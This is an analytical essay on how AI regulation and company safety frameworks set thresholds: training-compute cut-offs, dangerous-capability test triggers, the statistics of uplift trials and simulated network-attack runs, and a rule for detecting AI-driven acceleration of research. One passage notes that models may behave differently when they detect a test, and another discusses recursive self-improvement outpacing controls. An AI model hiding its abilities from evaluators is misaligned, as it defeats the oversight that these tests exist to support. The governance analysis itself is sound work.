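| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore restore coverage of this capability for only about two years at the slower rate. If a legislature needed a year to agree on the change, much of that period would pass before the new threshold took effect.

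The threefold rate has some empirical support. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous capability such as planning a cyberattack could be quite different, especially if the improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

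Cheaper hardware also makes a fixed compute threshold outdated, but in the opposite direction. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. If the price of computation halves, so do these costs, and companies with smaller budgets begin to cross the threshold.

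A fixed threshold can thus become too high to catch a dangerous capability while also becoming low enough to catch ordinary companies. If the law is meant to catch every model above some absolute level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, but if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they spend more. Under the AI Act, the Commission is to consider both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, which may call for opposite changes to the threshold.

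### The dispute of late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic's representatives were circulating a draft federal AI bill among members of Congress. The bill would let a court block dangerous models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his 17 October post, in which he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument on 30 November that large laboratories could bear compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. The article puts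 leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Four days later, by contrast, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he also attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI plays a larger role in algorithmic research. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

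McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones fell below the line or by how much. He also has an interest in the outcome, since his statement supports Anthropic's own proposal. But the disclosure gives competitors useful information, and the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently, though he concedes that he cannot see its rivals' data.

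His figures and the one in EconoTimes are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the leading models from other companies used more than ten times as much compute as most of Anthropic's. Laboratories generally keep these numbers secret, so the public debate over where to set the threshold lacks data that would help settle it.

If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have required a published report under SB 53, however capable they were, because that duty applies only to each new frontier model. Anthropic would still have to publish and follow a safety framework if it had trained even one model above 10^26, since that is enough to make it a frontier developer. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but these counts are a poor measure of the law's coverage if some of the strongest models stay below the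 threshold.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. The report gives no compute figure for the OpenAI models involved, so this example is weaker evidence than his statement about Anthropic's own models.

Sacks's objection has some merit against a threshold based on compute alone, because at the prices assumed above a well-funded start-up could already afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and more will be able to as chips improve. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only large developers, which is how McCandlish describes Anthropic's proposal, because that rule would cover a start-up only if it also met a size test. The two sides could narrow their disagreement by negotiating over the size test, and the compute threshold could then be low.

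### Other ways to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four types of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model itself (such as its benchmark results) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). The report advises against relying on general characteristics of the developer. It describes training compute as the most attractive cost measure for now, but best used in combination with other measures. A news article, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, quotes the report's description of compute as an "initial filter" that can cheaply identify candidates for closer scrutiny.

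**Revenue and spending.** A revenue test protects small companies, but it can miss a well-funded company without sales. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an American AI laboratory, at $32 billion in 2025 although it had no product. A proposed ballot initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures that could cover such a company, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and annual AI research spending above $500 million. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the companies would also need to control systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission. These financial measures do not show whether a model is dangerous, and each needs its own accounting rules. For instance, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier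 AI Act (SB 1047)* had to specify that developers price fine-tuning at average cloud rates on the day it starts and that the dollar limits rise with inflation.

The AI Act uses the number of users as one criterion for designation. User numbers are a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty model could affect, but they become available only after release. A threshold based on them would also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and a model with few users could still help one of them cause a catastrophe.

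**Post-training compute.** Counting reinforcement learning is clearly better than leaving it out. On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data that show why. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, had proposed an industry limit based on *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means a better prediction. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures that Kaplan set against Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

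| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that counted only pre-training would have the same problem. Counting all training compute removes that incentive, but a more efficient method of reinforcement learning could still raise capability without adding much compute.

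**Inference compute** is the computing power used each time someone runs a model. More of it can improve answers by letting the model work longer on a problem or make several attempts. It cannot serve as an early filter, because users decide how much to use and developers cannot know the total before training. It may be more useful as a testing condition, with evaluators giving the model as much as a determined user could afford. In November 2026, California's expert panel proposed requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use for another purpose, automating AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

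Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the broadest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that much of the improvement in models comes from techniques that training compute does not measure. If governments do use compute, she recommended that they combine it with other measures of risk and replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, such as a percentile of recent models. A relative threshold would follow the frontier automatically, but it would miss models with dangerous capabilities once the frontier had moved past them. It would also make it harder for developers to know before training whether the law would apply.

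Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. They defend the more modest use of selecting models for further scrutiny, because compute is easy to measure and known early, and a threshold based on it is hard to evade. Compute then serves as a monitoring threshold, which answers much of Hooker's criticism about false alarms.

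Heim and Koessler's defence is a weaker answer to missed warnings, because a model that falls below an initial filter never reaches the more careful tests. McCandlish's statement suggests that this may already be happening with capable models. The defence therefore depends on keeping the threshold low enough or on having another way to select models, such as designation under the AI Act. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that would reduce the problem by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

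Any power to extend the rules requires trust in whoever holds it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, but thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* recounts one early critic's objection that a regulator could move the thresholds. A recent executive order goes further and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure for its voluntary scheme, according to Mondaq. Legislators could limit this discretion by writing the criteria for changing a threshold into the statute, requiring published reasons, and giving developers a right to contest the decision.

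## Dangerous-capability tests as triggers

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it does not show what a model can do. To find out, evaluators use dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could carry out or assist a step in a harmful scenario, such as troubleshooting work with a pathogen or taking over a company's network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to do the same.

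### From a description to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out a route from a feared harm to a decision about a model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the capability. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological threats, the route has five steps:

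1. Staff describe how the harm could come about and write the threshold in words. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat without precedent.
2. They choose automated tests as proxies, covering the stages of producing a weapon. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability.
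3. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available tools, because attackers may jailbreak the released model.
4. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study.
5. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation under the oversight of a board committee.

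The group considers the score along with how reliable the tests were and any other evidence. This lets it correct for a bad test, but also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from predicting the decision from the score.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an explicit safety margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model could reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. Suppose a score of 80 marks the dangerous level, scores rise by 4 points a month, and assessments take place every six months. The alert would have to come at 56 or lower (80 − 6 × 4), or at 32 or lower if scores rose twice as fast. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up.

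When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but unless Google publishes its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting the threshold or avoiding the consequences of reaching it.

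Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that the risk remains low. Such a policy does not become outdated when a benchmark saturates. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment, and without an agreed rule for judging when a threshold has been crossed, the policy's thresholds are not complete triggers.

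### Where the companies' thresholds cannot be compared

The table paraphrases the three companies' thresholds. Google DeepMind's wording comes from its September 2025 framework, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, lower level | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
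| Biological, upper level | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | None |
| Cyber, lower level | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | None | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
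| Cyber, upper level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | None |

The lower biological levels look similar, but the companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For its upper level, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose novices complete a task 10 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 15 percent with a 2023 model and 30 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is then threefold against the 2021 baseline and twofold against the 2023 baseline.

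OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Google has since added a lower "tracked" level for significant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that fall below its critical level.

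Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reports that every member of this industry body identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework. Anthropic is a member, but that same month it removed the cyber category from its policy without having settled on a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that in April OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The company could still restrict the model, but outsiders could not check its decision against an earlier commitment.

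Companies can also change a threshold's wording. Anthropic's earlier upper biological threshold covered models that significantly help teams backed by experts. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of that description. It revised the threshold in May to track the feared scenario more closely. The new text is probably better, since almost any capable model gives an expert some significant help. But the revision came only after models had met the literal terms of the old text, which weakens the assurance that a threshold written in advance is supposed to give. OpenAI's wording may change too. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is revising its framework.

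### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies choose their own thresholds, but the chapter sets conditions that those thresholds must meet.

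Signatories must define *risk tiers* based on a model's capabilities, and may also use other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level, so a company whose model reaches its highest tier has to define another. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached.

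When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment (for instance, because someone builds better tools for it), the tests failed to bring out its full ability, or attackers get around the safeguards. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, so two companies could use very different margins and each claim to comply.

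Signatories must also choose *trigger points* for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. These can depend on time, training compute, development stage, the number of people with access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. A company might, for example, run automated tests whenever training compute doubles and again before it lets the model control a web browser. Trigger points are monitoring thresholds because reaching one leads only to more testing, though a worrying result can lead to a full assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take measures such as restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market.

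The requirement for measurable tiers is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which relies on argument. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond that policy in separate documents. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists cyber offence and weapons among its systemic risks. Readers may therefore need to look beyond a company's best-known safety policy to find which thresholds bind it.

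### Proving a capability and ruling it out

A single success under fair conditions can show that a model has a capability. Ruling the capability out is harder, because a failure may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompt, gave the model too little time or chose an unsuitable task. Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, warns in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that companies tend to blur this difference. He distinguishes exploring what a model can do from giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second method can support a claim about the limit of the model's ability.

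Evaluators may be unable either to demonstrate a dangerous capability or to rule it out. Under *precautionary activation*, the developer in that case applies the safeguards tied to a threshold without having found that the model has crossed it.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the step as a precaution. Anthropic had ruled out the relevant weapons capability for earlier models but could no longer clearly do so. The safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and restricted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected them to cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

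OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the test for its High level. It still treated the agent as High and added monitoring of conversations about biology. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5 soon afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, which it designated Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

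Precaution was sensible in these three biological cases of 2025 because the safeguards targeted a narrow range of topics and the possible harm was very large. The same rule would be far more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level for biology, where the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer facing a halt has a strong incentive to conclude that it has ruled the capability out.

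Precautionary activation also leaves open, sometimes for a long time, whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's provisional status was still in place for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, when the company described the threshold as too vague to apply with confidence. By contrast, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its biological threshold in November 2025. The published decisions do not show whether the models differed in ability or the companies required different amounts of evidence.

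### An uplift of 1.97 against a signal of 2

Even a well-designed trial can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold when the result is close to it. Anthropic has run trials with experts to measure uplift, which is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. The company had chosen an uplift of 2 as its signal for concern. One trial gave 1.82 and a later one gave 1.97. Anthropic reported neither figure with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result.

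An invented example shows why the interval matters. Suppose each group had ten people, the group without the model averaged 40 points out of 100, and individual scores had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 points. The 95 percent interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.4 for the first trial and from about 1.5 to 2.6 for the second. Both intervals include 2, so neither trial could show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Each group would need around 3,000 people for the interval around a result of 1.97 to exclude 2.

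The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the trigger fires whenever the interval includes 2, it fires in both trials, but if the whole interval must be above 2, it fires in neither. A company that compares only the central estimate with 2 makes this choice without saying so. Recruiting thousands of experts is unrealistic, so the practical remedy is to state beforehand how the interval will determine whether the trigger fires.

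The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the comparison group averages 60 points out of 100, even a perfect score with the model gives an uplift of only 1.67, and the trigger can never fire. Evaluators should therefore report both groups' scores and choose tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

### Three completions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. A checkpoint saved later in the model's development completed it in 6 of 10. The observed success rate doubled, but ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

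The exact 95 percent interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7 to 65 percent. Three or more successes would occur about 2.5 percent of the time at a true rate of 7 percent, as would three or fewer at a true rate of 65 percent. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and have the same success rate.

| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
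| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. With nine completions in total across the 20 runs, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these runs alone are weak evidence of it.

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 50 percent and tests a model whose true rate is 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of telling the two rates apart, with a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist, the regulator needs

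n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 47 runs.

The 1.96 reflects the accepted risk of finding a difference that isn't real, the 0.84 reflects the required chance of detecting one that is, and 0.2 is the difference between the rates. Comparing two models takes about 93 runs of each, because both rates are uncertain. The AISI runs used up to 100 million tokens each, so 47 of them could use 4.7 billion tokens.

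Anterola and colleagues avoid choosing a percentage. Their proposed cyber trigger fires when the lower end of the interval is above zero. A single completion always puts it above zero; for 1 completion in 10 runs, it is about 0.3 percent. The trigger therefore requires only one complete attack, although the rule was intended to prevent a single lucky run from setting it off.

One complete attack is still a defensible trigger, since it proves that the model can do the whole task at least sometimes. Models that fail every run are harder to judge. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of several models with no completions in 10 runs as below 5 percent, but those results are consistent with rates of up to 31 percent. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident, on a one-sided test, that the rate was below 5 percent. More runs also make a model more likely to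 set off the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of doing so in 10 runs and a 92 percent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues are therefore right to want the number of runs fixed in advance.

The choice of score also affects whether a model sets off a trigger. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6. A trigger based on average progress would not distinguish between them.

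### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, better instructions and more time. On the AISI network attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A threshold is therefore incomplete without a stated token budget, because a developer could get a lower score by allowing the model fewer tokens. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may discover better techniques after release.

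Attackers can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. The real figure would be lower where a failed attempt alerts the defenders, but a single-run score can still greatly understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Saturation makes it harder to rule capabilities out. Painter gives the example of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. Language models did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. In February 2025, he expected that tasks of this length might soon be too easy. Once models pass every practical test, precautionary activation becomes the norm. Painter suggests that triggers may then have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports, and that developers will have to show that their safeguards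 work instead of showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score does not always mean that a capability is absent.

### The American classified benchmark

The United States has chosen a capability threshold whose details are secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced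 Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August 2026.

The threshold applies only to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help with biological weapons but not with hacking. The section that creates the threshold does not include the compute figure that Mondaq describes.

Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose them. The order does not require developers to submit models, and it explicitly rules out using the relevant section to introduce mandatory licensing or approval before release. The benchmark therefore works as a monitoring threshold for developers who choose to take part.

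There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Realistic tasks could reveal flaws in government systems or show attackers what works, and developers could train their models on published questions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts at an AISI and OECD meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit did not resolve how to make thresholds harder to game. Officials can also draw on knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI says it has not set a nuclear threshold because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

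Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the benchmark measures the right capability, how many runs it uses or whether it has saturated. Developers cannot tell in advance whether their next model will be covered, and competitors cannot see whether officials treat everyone alike. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The NSA also collects intelligence by breaking into foreign computer systems, so it has its own interest in early access to models that are good at hacking.

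These objections apply more strongly to the threshold than to the tasks. The government could keep the tasks classified and still publish a description of the capability, the number of runs, the safety margin and the rule for deciding borderline cases. Secrecy does limited damage while participation is voluntary, but if Congress attached binding duties to the designation, a developer would need enough information to contest it.

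## Triggers on the speed of AI progress

Dangerous-capability tests examine one model at a time, but some of the danger comes from how quickly the next model follows, because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards. If a safeguard takes a year to build and AI progress runs at five times its usual speed, models will make what would normally be five years of progress before the safeguard is ready. AI systems that do AI research could cause such an acceleration.

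Because automated AI research does not lead to one particular kind of harm, Anterola and colleagues treat it separately from misuse. Faster progress would leave defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons lagging behind newer models and might make those models harder to understand. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and the successor does the same.

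Competition could make this worse. As Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out, developers currently need more computing power to build better models, and waiting for it slows everyone down. If AI-written software could replace some of that computing power, the delays would shrink and companies might feel they had to rush to avoid falling behind.

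The acceleration may not happen. A talk titled *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists several possible bottlenecks: improvements may become harder to find, new models take time to train, and experiments use expensive computing power. The speaker considers none of them decisive and warns that a burst of progress could arrive just as dangerous capabilities emerge and older methods of controlling models stop working. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

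Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model how this harm would unfold because there is no past case to study. They propose a trigger based on the speed of AI progress, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already mention in their thresholds.

### How fast is too fast?

The three companies measure progress against different baselines and over different periods. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

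| | Required speed | Baseline | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Double | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | A year's progress against two years' at baseline | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A generational improvement in one fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | The model causes the improvement |
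| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

In Anthropic's example of what doubling the rate of AI progress means, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled only if developers achieve that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different because it may produce much less than twice the progress.

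OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of an accelerated time for such a step is four weeks. This implies that a comparable step took about 20 weeks in 2024. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration counts as substantial. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Nobody outside Google can tell from the threshold how close those signs are to meeting it.

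### Deriving the five-times rule

Anterola and colleagues derive a common rule from the extra progress that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds imply. If *r* is the baseline rate per year, doubling it for a year adds (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*, or one extra year of ordinary progress. Five times the baseline for *m* months adds (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *rm*/3. These are equal when *m* = 3. The result is the same if capability grows exponentially, as long as both companies use the same baseline rate.

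They therefore read OpenAI's "several months" as three months. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit as well. Under this rule, a company crosses the threshold when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the baseline rate for at least three months.

To apply it, an evaluator takes a company's newest frontier model and an earlier one released at least three months before. The evaluator divides the rise in capability score by the time between the two releases and compares the result with the baseline rate *r*₀:

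(new score − earlier score) ÷ (new date − earlier date) ≥ 5 × *r*₀

The two thresholds differ more than their equal amounts of extra progress suggest. A company advancing at three times the baseline for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice the amount implied by Anthropic's threshold, without ever triggering the five-times rule. Anterola and colleagues offer the rule as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted, so it can't replace Anthropic's stricter threshold.

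### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks on one scale, so that it stays useful after individual benchmarks saturate. Anthropic uses a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

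| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the three-month condition requires a comparison with Opus 4.5. The score rose by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year (16 ÷ 134 × 365). For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16.4 points a year (16 ÷ 357 × 365). The ratio is 2.7, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score slightly above 175 to cross it. Even the comparison with Opus 4.6, which ignores the three-month condition, gives a ratio of only 3.3.

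The scores come from a chart and may be slightly off. If each were wrong by up to one point, the ratio could be between 2.1 and 3.4, which would not change the verdict. The baseline is a bigger weakness, because Anterola and colleagues drew the trend line through only two models' scores in this example, although they recommend fitting it to many.

A ratio of 2.7 is above Anthropic's factor of 2, but it does not show that Anthropic crossed its own threshold, because the ratio covers about four months and Anthropic's definition refers to a year. Over the 407 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, the score rose by 23 points, or 20.6 a year. That is only 1.3 times the baseline, because the rapid rise followed nine months of progress below the baseline rate.

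Also, Anthropic's baseline is the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate from 2024 to early 2025 is a poor substitute if the company has since gained more chips and staff. If those alone would have raised progress to 25 points a year, the rise of 43.6 points would be only 1.7 times the correct baseline. Finally, Anthropic has to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and test scores cannot show that. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company can act before it has a year of scores.

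### Choices that decide the answer

Anterola and colleagues insist on a baseline from a fixed period. To see why, suppose progress becomes 50 percent faster every year. A regulator who compares each year with the one before always finds a ratio of 1.5, so a trigger set at a factor of 2 or 5 never fires. Against a fixed first year, the ratio passes 2 after two years and 5 after four.

The baseline period also affects how easily the trigger is set off. OpenAI uses 2024, while Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 until version 3.0 of its policy. If progress was already speeding up by 2024, using that year alone gives a higher baseline and makes the trigger harder to set off. Anthropic's present baseline, the rate of progress without AI's help, fits the risk better than either period. But AI now contributes to progress, so outsiders can't check that rate against a record.

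The index can also affect the result. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the rate of increase depends little on which benchmarks the index includes, though its designers will have to keep adding harder ones. If newer models benefit more than older ones from better tools or more inference compute, testing without these will understate recent progress. METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete is a possible alternative, but it was close to saturation by May 2026.

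Release dates are a convenient measure of time because they are public, but companies choose them. If Mythos Preview had scored 176, it would have crossed the threshold with a ratio of 5.2. If Anthropic had released the same model 60 days later, the ratio would have been 3.6. Anterola and colleagues prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, and they suggest external audits if developers delay releases to avoid the threshold.

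A company may have good reasons to delay a model's release. As of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anyone who measured progress by release dates would see a slowdown even if Anthropic's unreleased models were improving as fast as ever.

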